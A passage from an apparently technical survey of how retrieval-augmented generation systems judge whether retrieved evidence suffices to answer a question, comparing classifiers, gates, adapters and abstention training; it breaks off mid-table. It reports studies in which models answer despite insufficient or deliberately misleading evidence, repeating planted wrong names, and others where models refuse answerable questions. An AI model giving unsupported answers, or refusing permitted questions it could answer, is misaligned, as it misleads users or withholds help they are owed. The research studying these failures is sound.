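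If several gaps occur together, it makes sense to resolve the ambiguity first, because it affects what to search for. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Is a pet allowed?" Without a location, the system can't retrieve the relevant rules. For the redundancy question, however, the system can find the two-year rule without any information about the user.

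A label alone is also a poor basis for writing a clarifying question. A generator given only the label "needs clarification" could ask about the contract when it should ask about the start date. Baidya's system passes the reason for the decision to the prompt used to write the question.

Certify, the method in *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (Sun, 2026), first breaks the question into required facts and notes which of them together imply another. It then searches for each required fact and accepts a passage only after checking that it concerns the right entity. Finally, it uses the if-then links between the facts to check whether they lead to an answer. If they do, it returns the smallest set of passages that supports the answer; otherwise, it abstains and lists the unmet requirements.

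For the redundancy question, the requirements would be the qualifying period and the user's length of service, which together settle the entitlement. If only the qualifying period is missing, the system should search for it, and if only the length of service is missing, it should ask the user. Sun's method, as described, can answer, search again or abstain, but it can't ask. Baidya's doesn't include searching again. A list of missing requirements could support both searching and asking, but it would be only as good as the breakdown of the question. Sun's guarantee that the decision is sound also assumes that the requirements, the retrieval and the links are all correct.

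*Query Suggestion for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Dynamic In-Context Learning* (Spaeh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two causes of missing information for agents that answer questions by calling tools such as databases. It labels a query "no workflow" if the agent's tools can't be combined to answer it, and "no knowledge" if the tools run but find no data. For example, an agent without access to order records has no workflow for a question about orders. If a typo makes a question refer to the year 2042, the agent may have a workflow but get an empty result.

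These labels lead to different repairs. For "no workflow", Spaeh and colleagues' system suggests a similar question of a kind that the agent can answer. For "no knowledge", it can keep the form of the question and replace the value that failed, such as the year. They acknowledge that the boundary between the two labels isn't sharp, because an agent may choose its next step based on what the previous step returned.

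### Questions that fit none of the labels

To test RAG systems, Peng and colleagues sort unanswerable requests into six categories. Underspecified requests roughly match "needs clarification", and out-of-database requests, which are on topic but have no answer in the documents, match "not answerable". The other four categories are false presuppositions, nonsense, requests for an unsupported format and requests that could cause harm.

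False presuppositions cause the most trouble for the short schemes. Suppose someone asks, "When will I get the redundancy pay I earned in my six months here?" Under the two-year rule, they haven't earned any. If the passages don't give a payment date, a classifier may return "insufficient", and the user learns only that the system couldn't find the date. A system that asks for clarification might ask when the job ended, which reinforces the mistake. If a passage does explain when employers pay out, the context looks sufficient and the generator may well give a date. In each case the system should correct the user, but none of the short schemes has a label that leads to a correction.

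A system needs evidence to identify a false presupposition. Peng and colleagues give the example of a request for the opening date of the first Disney resort in Georgia. If the index has no page about a resort in Georgia, the resort might not exist or the page might be missing. A complete list of Disney resorts would show whether the resort exists.

Peng and colleagues rate false presuppositions as easy for language models to handle and underspecified requests as hard. This suggests that a generator can often correct a false premise by itself. A strict gate could therefore make the system worse on these questions by blocking the correction.

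The remaining categories depend less on the documents. A filter can usually recognise a request for a photo in a text-only system, or a nonsensical question like "How do I turn purple into time?", before any search. Harmful requests need a separate check, because the system should decline them even when the context is sufficient to answer them.

The reason for declining can matter as much as the decision. In their evaluation, Peng and colleagues accept a response to a request for an unsupported format only if it explains that the system can't handle that format. For an underspecified request, they accept an explicit refusal, a clarifying question or an answer that balances several perspectives. A system that always refused underspecified requests could therefore score as well on this measure as one that asked the right question, although Peng and colleagues also count clarifying questions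 separately.

*AbstentionBench*, an abstention benchmark drawn from 20 datasets, adds subjective questions and questions with unknown answers. If nobody knows the answer, neither searching again nor asking the user will help. But if a retrieved document states that the answer is unknown, the system can report that and cite the document.

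## The argument for judging in a separate step

Whatever labels a system uses, something has to produce them, and the generator itself could do it. The operator adds a line to the prompt telling the model to decline when the documents don't contain the answer, and the system needs no classifier. The case for a separate step has to show that this isn't enough. Chen and colleagues and Joren and colleagues each argue parts of that case. In full, it rests on four claims:

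1. Generators often answer from insufficient context even when the prompt tells them to abstain.
2. Models often recognise that something is missing when the prompt asks only about that.
3. A verdict that controls the next step turns this recognition into behaviour.
4. The errors this prevents outweigh the errors it adds.

The evidence is uneven, and much of it supports judging explicitly before answering, which a model can also do in a single call.

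### Do generators abstain when the prompt tells them to?

Chen and colleagues told 12 generators to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models came from seven families and had between 135 million and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Each one received 300 questions with sufficient evidence and 300 with insufficient evidence. The generators answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the insufficient cases, and they also refused up to 29.7% of the sufficient ones. Half of them are shown here:

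| Generator | Answered despite insufficient evidence | Refused despite sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 99.3% | 0.3% |
| Zephyr-7B | 82.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 27.0% |
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% |

A model's refusal rate on insufficient cases is informative only alongside its rate on sufficient ones. Qwen3-0.6B refused 46% of the insufficient cases but also 30% of the sufficient ones, so its refusals are only a weak sign that the evidence was insufficient. Phi-4 did better, refusing 60% of the insufficient cases and 18% of the sufficient ones.

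The test is hard. Many of its insufficient contexts differ from sufficient ones by a single passage, and the generators had at most 24 tokens for their answers, which left no room to reason. The test also cut passages to 1,600 characters. If that removed the crucial sentence from some of the "sufficient" cases, the generators were right to refuse them. None of the 12 generators is among the strongest commercial models.

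There is some evidence on stronger models, though only from 2024. Joren and colleagues found that adding retrieved documents made models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's changed little, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is intended, since the documents often contained the answer. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the documents didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

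The best evidence against a separate step comes from Mohammadi's pilot, where adding one sentence to the prompt nearly eliminated unsupported claims about parts of the question the material didn't cover. Without that sentence, the prompt only introduced the model as an advisory assistant and gave it the material, so the high starting rates reflect a lack of guidance rather than models ignoring instructions.

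The effect of the added sentence hardly depends on which model grades the responses. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the two models in the pilot, also graded the responses, including its own, so the result could have reflected lenient grading. When Mohammadi had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, grade the same responses, the added sentence still cut the rate from 0.85 to 0.02 for Claude Haiku and from 0.93 to 0.09 for Llama.

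The stronger judge did find more cases of another error, in which a model answers a covered part of the question but overstates what the material supports. For example, a model might answer with a flat "no" when the material says only that many job sites prohibit bots. With the instruction, this judge found unsupported additions in 17% of Claude's covered parts and 19% of Llama's. A sufficiency check wouldn't prevent these errors, because the context covers the question.

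Mohammadi's cases may have easier gaps. They leave out a whole topic, such as living costs when the question also asks about tuition and part-time work, whereas Chen and colleagues often removed one link in a chain of facts. The models could also write at length and answer the parts they had material for.

### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested the same questions with different contexts, so any change in abstention had to come from the context. Three small models (Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) answered questions from HotpotQA and from Natural Questions, a set of mostly simple factual questions. The "missing" context held five highly ranked search results that didn't contain the answer. The "misleading" context held four passages without the answer and one that originally contained it but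 that Setiawan had edited to support a wrong answer, for instance by replacing the singer Tami Lynn with Anne Archer.

When explicitly instructed to abstain, the models answered at most 1% of the questions when the evidence was missing. When the evidence was misleading, they answered 41.6% on average, from 13.6% for Phi-4-mini on HotpotQA to 74.3% for Llama on Natural Questions. About 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. Telling the models to reason about whether the evidence was sufficient before deciding lowered the average only to 37.8%, and it made them abstain more often on questions they could have answered.

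This failure doesn't support using a sufficiency classifier, because even a perfect one would let the generator repeat the wrong name. Sufficiency doesn't depend on whether the sources are true. Setiawan makes the same point about prompts, which have the model judge whether the context is sufficient, not whether it is correct. Catching a planted name requires a different check, such as comparing sources.

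The near-perfect result on missing evidence is a problem for the argument, because these are small models of the kind that did badly in the 12-generator test. One reason may be that the contexts had no supporting passages left, which makes the gap easier to see. The output format may also have helped, because Setiawan's software made every response fill in a decision field with "answer" or "abstain" alongside the answer itself. Having to record that decision is already partway to making a separate judgement. Even without an instruction to abstain, the models answered fewer than 4% of the questions with missing evidence, except for Phi-4-mini on Natural Questions, which answered 26.7%.

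A smaller test also found that an extra component added little. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) compares an instruction to abstain with the same instruction plus a gate, on 50 questions. The instruction alone brought hallucination to 0% for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. For the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding the gate lowered it from 6% to 4%. The combined system also kept the instruction's main drawback, since GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still declined to answer 10% of the answerable questions.

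Generators instructed to abstain from unanswerable questions often answer anyway. However, the evidence comes from small and medium-sized models that were given passages that nearly answer the question and were allowed only a short reply. A well-worded prompt may be enough for an operator with a strong model and documents that either cover a topic or don't.

### Recognising a gap without acting on it

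If a model can't tell that evidence is missing, asking it to check in a separate call won't help. The argument therefore depends on models being able to tell when evidence is missing but failing to act on that knowledge when they write answers.

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) looked for this pattern in ambiguous questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. They gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified about 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked for an answer, the models typically gave one more than 95% of the time. The models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions, and less often once they had retrieved passages. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards answers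 people find helpful, so models learn not to express uncertainty.

The gap is probably smaller than it looks from these numbers. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, and a model that called every question ambiguous would score 100% on the ambiguous ones without being able to tell the two apart. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, with about 90% accuracy on clear questions and only 15–27% on ambiguous ones. The answering prompt also asked for an answer and didn't invite clarifying questions, so the two settings differ in their instructions as well as in what the model had to judge. The models are old by now (the newest is GPT-4.1), and an ambiguous question is different from insufficient evidence.

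*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence by examining the reasoning within a single response. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so a judge model can read those steps and check whether the reasoning model detected that information was missing. The questions were under-specified, many of them mathematics problems missing a necessary premise, and the experiment did not involve retrieval.

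DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B detected that information was missing in 45.3% of these under-specified questions but abstained on only 18.6%. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking detected it in 52.9% and abstained on 21.1%. A hand check of 200 abstentions found that the model had detected the problem in every one, so the abstentions can be treated as a subset of the detections. Out of every 100 questions, the DeepSeek model therefore abstained on about 19, detected the problem but answered anyway on about 27, and did not detect it on about 55.

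Those 27 cases are what we would expect if the argument is right, and they show the gap between expressing doubt and withholding an answer more clearly than a comparison between two prompts. But in twice as many cases, the model did not flag any missing information. Withholding the answer whenever the model expressed doubt would still leave most of the under-specified questions with an unsupported answer, unless asking directly about missing information also makes the model detect it more often.

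A model's recognition that a question is unanswerable may also vary in strength. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models give abstention a lower probability when they fail to abstain than when they abstain correctly. In some cases where a model seems to ignore this recognition, the recognition may have been too weak to outweigh a plausible answer. The paper's remedy is to monitor the reasoning for signs of recognition, then insert a prompt that encourages the model to abstain.

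Asking a very small model directly whether the context is sufficient works little better than guessing. Chen and colleagues gave the sufficiency prompt from Joren and colleagues to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its pairwise accuracy (how often it ranked the sufficient member of a matched pair higher) was 0.540, where guessing gives 0.5. GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model from 2026, reached 0.784 with the same prompt.

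### Letting the verdict control the next step

Part of the third claim follows from the system's design. If the software calls the generator only after a "sufficient" verdict, the generator can't answer after an "insufficient" one, even if it would otherwise have produced a confident answer. An instruction in a prompt can't guarantee this.

How much a separate judging step helps depends on how accurate its verdicts are. Chen and colleagues put their own small classifier in front of the same 12 generators, which were still instructed to abstain. The average rate of answering on insufficient evidence fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, so the classifier stopped about a fifth of the answers it should have stopped. The rate of answering on sufficient evidence also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%.

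The gate stopped about 12 answers per 100 insufficient cases and 8 per 100 sufficient ones, so whether it does more good than harm depends on how common each kind of case is and how serious a wrong answer is.

If the same model judges the context and writes the answer, it may make the same errors in both calls. In the *Parasite* example, a model that would mistake the award year, 2019, for the director's year of birth when writing an answer might do the same when judging the context, and label it sufficient.

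A hypothetical example shows how much it matters whether the classifier and the generator make the same mistakes. Suppose a generator would answer 60 of 100 insufficient contexts, and the same model, used as a classifier, wrongly approves 40 of the 100. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, the system gives about 24 unsupported answers, which is 60% of the 40. If the generator would answer all 40 of the approved contexts, the system gives 40. The classifier's accuracy is the same in both cases, so an operator has to test the classifier and generator together to see the difference.

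Setiawan describes a check that inherits the model's errors, although it tests for wrong evidence rather than missing evidence. The model answers once from the passages and once from memory, and the system abstains if the two answers conflict and the model is reasonably confident in the remembered one. Answers based on misleading evidence fell from 41.6% to 13.3%, but the share of questions answered when the passages were fully supportive also fell, from 79.3% to 33.4%.

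A second version used another model to test whether any passage contradicted the remembered answer. It kept more of the good answers (54.7%), but failed when the model's memory and the edited passage gave the same wrong answer. With Phi-4-mini on HotpotQA, the memory call abstained on 95% of questions, so the check had almost nothing to compare.

An obvious response is to use a different model as the classifier, as in the gate that Chen and colleagues tested. Two models may still make the same mistakes, since they learn from similar text.

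### One call or two?

None of these studies shows that the judgement has to happen in a separate call. A model can give a verdict and then an answer in the same call, and Gu and colleagues tried prompting for this as a baseline. They told the models to check whether they had all the necessary information before reasoning further, and to say clearly if any was missing.

This raised abstention on under-specified questions from 18.6% to 52.7% for the DeepSeek model and from 21.1% to 65.8% for the Qwen model. Both models also detected gaps more often, in 56.5% and 72.8% of cases respectively. When they detected a gap, they abstained more than 90% of the time, up from about 40%. Accuracy on well-defined questions fell by about three points.

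A second call that only enforced abstention where the models had already detected a gap would have raised abstention by only another four points for DeepSeek and seven for Qwen. To raise abstention much further, the second call would have to help the model detect gaps that it misses when it judges and answers together.

Gu and colleagues then trained the models to begin with a marked answerability judgement and to stop there if the verdict was "unanswerable". Abstention rose to 88.5% for DeepSeek and 72.4% for Qwen, and their responses matched the verdict more than 99% of the time. Accuracy on well-defined questions was lower than in the original models, by about five points for DeepSeek and four for Qwen. The model still produces the judgement and the answer in a single call. Software could get a similar guarantee without training by reading the verdict as the model writes it and cutting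 the response off if it is negative.

So the open question is whether a model judges evidence better when the prompt doesn't also ask it to answer. There are reasons to think it might. A model that expects to write an answer could be more inclined to find the evidence adequate, and a shorter prompt leaves less to get wrong. But an experiment would need to keep everything else the same, with one model, one set of contexts and one wording of the sufficiency question:

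- In the one-call version, the model gives its verdict and then, if the verdict is "sufficient", its answer.
- In the two-call version, the model gives only its verdict, and the software makes a second call for the answer if the verdict is "sufficient".

In both versions, the software should enforce a negative verdict, so that any difference comes from the separation rather than the enforcement. The comparison should also hold coverage equal, because a system can look safer by declining more often. A third version, with the usual instruction to abstain but no explicit verdict, would show how much of the benefit comes from stating a verdict alone.

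No published study appears to have compared one call with two for sufficiency judgements. *Cooperative Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Question Answering* (2025) comes nearest, making the comparison for two other tasks, completing a chain of reasoning and then reasoning to the answer. On HotpotQA, separate calls raised the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one for every model tested, from 58.7% to 64.2% for Gemma 2 9B, from 59.9% to 64.9% for Gemma 2 27B and from 63.1% to 64.7% for GPT-4o-mini. If sufficiency judgements behave similarly, separation would help small models most. But the result may not carry over, because both calls in that experiment were steps towards an answer and neither could stop the system from giving one.

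### Training the generator to abstain

The main rival to a separate classifier is a generator that has learned to abstain. It needs no extra component when the system runs, and it may pick up distinctions that are hard to put into a prompt. (In *PassiveQA*, Baidya trains a planner to make the decision.)

Joren and colleagues tried the simplest form by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 2,000 questions with retrieved context. One version of the training data kept all the correct answers. A second replaced a random 20% of them with "I don't know", and a third did the same for 400 questions whose context an autorater had labelled insufficient. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which each model abstained, followed by the percentage it got wrong.

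| Model and dataset | No fine-tuning | Correct answers only | Random "I don't know" | "I don't know" for insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MuSiQue | 53.6 / 26.8 | 31.4 / 39.4 | 37.2 / 36.0 | 38.8 / 36.2 |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 40.4 / 22.8 | 27.6 / 33.0 | 28.6 / 32.2 | 30.4 / 31.6 |
| Mistral, MuSiQue | 11.8 / 59.4 | 0 / 68.6 | 1.2 / 75.8 | 2.2 / 74.8 |
| Mistral, HotpotQA | 9.2 / 44.2 | 0 / 56.6 | 0.8 / 57.6 | 2.0 / 56.8 |

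Every fine-tuned model abstained less and gave more wrong answers than the original. Adding "I don't know" answers to the training data only slightly reduced this effect, and using them for the examples with insufficient context worked barely better than using them for random examples.

This is a weak version of the rival approach, though. The autorater labelled 55.4% of the MuSiQue test contexts insufficient. If the training questions were similar, about 1,100 of the 2,000 had insufficient context, and the model was trained to abstain on only 400 of those and to answer the other 700 or so anyway.

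*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a better-designed method based on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model has to mark whether it is relying on the evidence or on its own knowledge. It gets 0.5 points for the correct format and another point for correctly judging whether the evidence is sufficient. It can earn more points, for quoting the right sentences and giving the right answer, only when the evidence is sufficient. When the evidence is insufficient, the model may still answer from memory with a warning, which the study counts as abstention, but the answer earns no points.

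Training improved the results, but the effect varied by model. On QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, Qwen3-4B flagged insufficient evidence 74.9% of the time after training, up from 42.2%, while its accuracy with sufficient evidence fell from 78.8% to 74.3%. On HotpotQA, it improved slightly on both measures. Llama 3.1 8B refused most HotpotQA questions before training. Afterward, it was better overall but less cautious: its accuracy with sufficient evidence rose from 27.4% to 88.9%, while the share of insufficient cases it flagged fell from 89.2% to 44.6%. The baseline in these comparisons was the untrained model with three worked examples in its prompt, including a refusal.

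Other training methods in the same comparison produced models that were good at either abstaining or answering, but not both. Qwen3-4B trained with TrustAlign abstained on 96.6% of HotpotQA questions with insufficient evidence, but correctly answered only 11.5% of those with sufficient evidence. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with ARENA correctly answered 87.8% of the questions with sufficient evidence, but never abstained. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to ARENA's reward, which doesn't account for missing evidence, so a model can score only by guessing.

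Chen and colleagues object that when training rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, the model learns the limits of its own knowledge rather than how to judge evidence. If it remembers the answer, it gets the reward whether or not the passages support that answer. Some methods explicitly train the model on the limits of its knowledge. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, test two of them. R-tuning finds questions that a model gets wrong and trains it to refuse them. In-context fine-tuning adds relevant and irrelevant documents to the training examples, and makes refusal the target only when the model does not know the answer with the context provided.

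R-tuning made the models refuse more questions that they could have answered, and in-context fine-tuning made them refuse fewer. Zhou and colleagues count the reduction as an improvement, but some of the recovered answers come from the model's memory when every retrieved document is irrelevant. Those answers are unacceptable in a system that must support each answer with a document. Zhou and colleagues also found that better refusals didn't reliably lead to higher accuracy or better-calibrated confidence.

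GRACE avoids most of this objection because its reward depends on the verdict about the evidence and gives no credit for a remembered answer. Whether a training method rewards recall depends on how its designers define the reward.

Chen and colleagues also object that trained abstention is tied to one model, and this objection is harder to avoid. An operator has to repeat the training whenever the model changes, and the Qwen and Llama results show that the same training method can shift two models' behaviour in different directions. Later training for other purposes can erode the abstention. Customers of a commercial model that runs only on its developer's servers may be able to supply training examples, but they can't choose the reward. A separate classifier works with any of these generators, and Joren and colleagues add that an operator can make it stricter or more lenient without affecting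 how the generator writes.

An operator who controls the generator's training can combine the two approaches. Chen and colleagues suggest including a classifier's sufficiency score in the reward, so that the generator learns to abstain based on the evidence instead of its own memory.

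## Classifiers that are prompted or fine-tuned language models

The quickest way to build a separate answerability classifier is to prompt an existing language model. This needs no training data, and the operator can change what counts as sufficient by editing the prompt. Fine-tuning needs labelled examples, but it can make a small model as good at this task as a much larger one.

### The sufficient-context autorater

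Joren and colleagues published the full prompt for their autorater, which they ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and other researchers have since used it as a baseline. The prompt contains the question, the retrieved passages and one sentence stating that the label is 1 if the context is sufficient to infer the answer and 0 if it isn't. It also gives a date on which the model should assume the user asked the question. This matters for a question like "How old is *Parasite*'s director?", because a passage may give his year of birth but not today's date.

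Before giving a label, the model has to list the smaller questions that would determine it, including any about arithmetic or about assumptions hidden in the user's question. It answers them one by one, writes an explanation and then gives the label in JSON. If the user asks when *Parasite*'s director was born, the list might be "Who directed *Parasite*?" and "When was that person born?" With only the director and award passages, the model can't answer the second question, so the label should be 0.

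The label comes last so that it can draw on the reasoning. Language models write one token at a time, and each token can depend only on the text before it, so reasoning written after the label could justify it but not change it.

The prompt also contains one worked example, with a question, passages, an explanation and a label. The labels matched human ones in 93% of 115 cases with the example and 87% without it, a difference of seven cases.

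The prompt is much shorter than the definition it is based on, and doesn't mention the limit of four reasoning steps, ambiguous questions like the one about Paris, or pages that contradict each other. The worked example may cover one of these, but otherwise the verdict depends on how the model interprets "sufficient to infer the answer". An operator who wants contradictory pages to count as insufficient should say so in the prompt.

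Writing out the reasoning also makes the user wait. Chen and colleagues tried a shorter prompt on their model with 1.5 billion parameters. It asks for a yes or no on whether a "diligent reader" could derive a definitive answer from the documents. The software computes a score from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible next tokens, so the model doesn't have to write anything. This is fast, can't produce a malformed label and lets the operator set a threshold, but it doesn't let the model reason first. The software also cuts each passage to 800 characters, so any evidence after that point is lost.

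### Splitting a context that is too long

Joren and colleagues also tested a cheaper autorater, FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter model that its developers trained for grading tasks in general. FLAMe can read only a short text at once, so they split the context into chunks of 1,600 tokens and asked whether each chunk was sufficient. If the model approved any chunk, the whole context counted as sufficient. At the 6,000-token limit that they used for their main analysis, this means up to four separate verdicts. (Their appendix prints the descriptions of FLAMe's two labels the wrong way round. This is probably a misprint, but anyone who reuses the prompt should correct it.)

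The rule works when one chunk contains all the necessary evidence, but it fails when the evidence is spread across chunks. Suppose the question is when *Parasite*'s director was born, and one chunk names the director while another gives his birth year. The model correctly labels each chunk "insufficient", so the rule wrongly labels the question unanswerable, even though the two chunks together answer it. A more accurate model wouldn't help, because both chunk labels are already correct. A model that approved the birth-year chunk because it had learned in training that Bong directed *Parasite* would get the right label for the question by ignoring the definition of "sufficient".

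The same problem can affect ordinary business questions. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* gives the example "What are the specs of the server used in Project X?" The project documents may contain only a server ID, with the specifications in another database. Even if the system searches again and finds the specifications, a classifier that reads the two documents in separate chunks will reject the context.

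Splitting can also make the classifier too lenient. If one chunk gives Bong's year of birth as 1969 and another gives it as 1959, each looks sufficient by itself, and no verdict takes the contradiction into account. False approvals also add up. If the classifier wrongly approves an insufficient chunk with probability *p*, and its errors on different chunks are independent, the probability that it wrongly approves a context of *n* insufficient chunks is

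1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 5% and four chunks, the formula gives about 19%. On the human-labelled cases, FLAMe found the same share of the sufficient contexts as Gemini but wrongly approved more of the insufficient ones. This is consistent with the formula, although FLAMe is also a smaller model, which may explain the difference.

The simplest solution is to use a model that can read the whole context at once, as most current models can at these lengths. If the context is still too long, the classifier could extract the relevant facts from each chunk and judge them together. This requires an extra call, and the extraction might miss the birth-year passage because that passage doesn't mention the film.

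### IBM's Granite adapter

*A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of add-ons for IBM's Granite 3.2 8B language model. One of them is fine-tuned to label a question as answerable or unanswerable from the documents provided.

The add-on is a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights. Training leaves the original model unchanged and adjusts only these. For a weight matrix W in the model, the adapter adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

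W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. IBM's adapter has a rank of 32, so B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows. Together they contain about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many as W. The operator can switch the adapter off to restore the original model, so one copy of Granite can both judge the context and write the answer.

Each turn in a chat model's input has a role, usually "user" or "assistant". To classify answerability, the software opens a turn with the role "answerability", and the adapted model generates one of its two labels. The label applies to the user's last turn, but the model's input includes the whole conversation. If a user asks who directed *Parasite* and then "When was he born?", the model needs the earlier exchange to identify "he".

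The settings that frreiss added in *Upload io.yaml* for one version of the adapter restrict the model's output to "answerable" or "unanswerable". The software then converts the token probabilities into a likelihood, between 0 and 1, that the question is answerable. An operator can therefore adjust the threshold, but the adapter does not explain what information is missing.

Danilevsky and colleagues trained the adapter on conversations about government documents, some written by people and some generated. Another language model, Mixtral, checked the labels and filtered out unreliable examples. They tested the adapter on SQuAD 2.0 and on MT-RAG, a benchmark of conversations that draw on retrieved documents:

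| Test | Unanswerable questions found | Answerable questions found | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 68.0% | 87.2% | 77.4 |
| MT-RAG | 89.3% | 82.4% | 86.1 |

Weighted F1 is the average of the two labels' F1 scores, weighted by the number of cases with each label. A baseline classifier built on the older Llama 2 7B scored 71.8 on SQuAD 2.0 and 87.1 on MT-RAG, so the adapter was clearly better on only one of the tests. The government documents in the training data come from MT-RAG's collection, which may have helped the adapter on that test. SQuAD 2.0 is a better test of unfamiliar material, and the adapter missed almost a third of the unanswerable questions there.

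In October 2025, IBM released adapters for two Granite 3.3 models and for GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights. IBM's *Intrinsics for Answerability Classification* reports that, with the adapters, accuracy on MT-RAG was 90.4% for the 2-billion-parameter Granite, 90.6% for the 8-billion-parameter Granite and 90.8% for GPT-OSS-20b. Without an adapter, the same models scored between 62% and 71%, and GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 82.5%. Training affected accuracy far more than size did in these tests, so a small fine-tuned model may suit operators who want to keep costs down.

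The adapters did much worse in another test, which used part of MT-RAG and supplied just five retrieved passages with each question. The table compares the adapters with the ordinary models, whose refusals count as "unanswerable" verdicts.

| Model | Unanswerable questions found | Answerable questions kept | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.2 8B | 8% | 97% | 50 |
| Granite 3.2 8B with adapter | 37% | 88% | 57 |
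| Granite 3.3 2B | 7% | 99% | 48 |
| Granite 3.3 2B with adapter | 37% | 89% | 56 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 10% | 99% | 49 |
| Granite 3.3 8B with adapter | 60% | 86% | 62 |

The combined score gives full credit for declining an unanswerable question. It gives credit for answering an answerable question according to how well the context supports the answer.

The adapters improved every model, but two of the three still classified more than 60% of the unanswerable questions as answerable. Performance may have dropped because a search returns the passages closest to the question, which makes missing information harder to notice. These results probably indicate performance in a live system better than the 90% accuracy figures do. They also show a difference between the 2B and 8B models that the main test didn't.

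According to IBM Research's *Building AI more like software*, the current release of the answerability adapter is part of a library available for all Granite 4.1 models. The announcement gives no scores for this adapter, though it does for another that checks whether a response meets a set of requirements.

IBM also offers a faster variant, the activated LoRA. After switching to an ordinary adapter, the model must process the whole prompt again, including the retrieved documents. An activated LoRA lets the model reuse its earlier computation. On MT-RAG, IBM found this variant about one percentage point less accurate, which is a small loss if the system has to process long documents for every question.

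The answerability adapter can't detect that a question is missing a detail or ask the user for it. IBM's *Granite RAG Library*, a set of six adapters for the smaller Granite 4.0 Micro, has a separate adapter that detects questions with no clear interpretation or several valid ones and writes a clarifying question. An operator could run both adapters to approximate the three labels "answerable", "needs clarification" and "not answerable", but would have to decide which output takes priority when they conflict.

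### A classifier trained from the same model as the answer writer

Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, also build the classifier and the answer writer from one model, Pythia-12b, training each separately. Unusually, their system, RETAIN, retrieves documents from the model's own pretraining data, which it can search because the data is public. It declines to answer if none of the retrieved documents contains the answer. The aim is to stop the model from answering questions about things it never learned.

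The classifier reads up to ten retrieved documents one at a time and gives a yes or no for each. The answer writer then receives the first document the classifier approved. Like the chunking rule, this misses evidence spread across documents. That matters less here because Kusuma and colleagues don't expect the model to combine facts from several documents.

The system's F1 score combines the accuracy of the answers it gives with the share of answerable questions it answers correctly. Adding the classifier raised the score from 40.0 to 46.6 when the generator had no special training, and from 19.7 to 58.6 when the generator had been trained to use retrieved documents. The trained generator scored poorly without the classifier because it had learned to treat every document it received as relevant.

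The classifier also chooses which document the writer sees, so not all of this gain comes from declining to answer. The experiment doesn't include a classifier built from a different model than the writer, so it can't show whether building both from the same model leads them to make the same mistakes.

### Asking what is missing

Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, argue that asking a model directly for a label works poorly when a question requires inference. In one example, the question asks for the purpose of a business grant. The context describes the grant as a scheme that lets local authorities keep part of the business rates they collect. A reader could take that as the purpose, but the model labelled the context insufficient.

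Their method starts by asking what information is missing:

1. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the question and context five times and describes what is missing each time. The software adds some randomness so that the answers vary.
2. An encoder turns the five descriptions into vectors, and the software picks the one that is most similar, on average, to the others.
3. A stronger model, GPT-4o, checks whether the supposedly missing information is in the context after all. If it is, the context counts as sufficient, and otherwise as insufficient.

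The readings are repeated because a single one is unreliable. One context reported that the band Metallica's earnings rose to $43.1 million in 2004 "thanks to" their tour, and the question was how much they earned from the tour. According to one reading, the context contained the answer, but according to another, the figure wasn't only for the tour. Across many questions, such disagreements became much more common when the number of readings rose from one to two, and levelled off after four.

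In the *Parasite* example with the director and award passages, most of the five descriptions would probably mention Bong's date of birth. GPT-4o wouldn't find it in the passages, so the label would be "insufficient". The system could then search for that date, which the label alone wouldn't identify as missing.

The final check catches cases where the small model reports a gap that doesn't exist, and it corrected up to 37% of the errors left after the second step. But it tests only one gap, so it can miss others. Suppose most of the descriptions wrongly list the director's name as missing, and only one lists the date of birth. GPT-4o finds the name, and the method classifies the context as sufficient even though the date is still missing.

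The table compares three methods by the percentage of contexts they labelled correctly. The direct method is the autorater prompt with one worked example, run on GPT-4o. The method in the middle column is adapted from MIGRES, an earlier system in which a model either answers the question or replies "unanswerable" and describes what is missing.

| Dataset | Direct label | Answer or "unanswerable" | Gap first |
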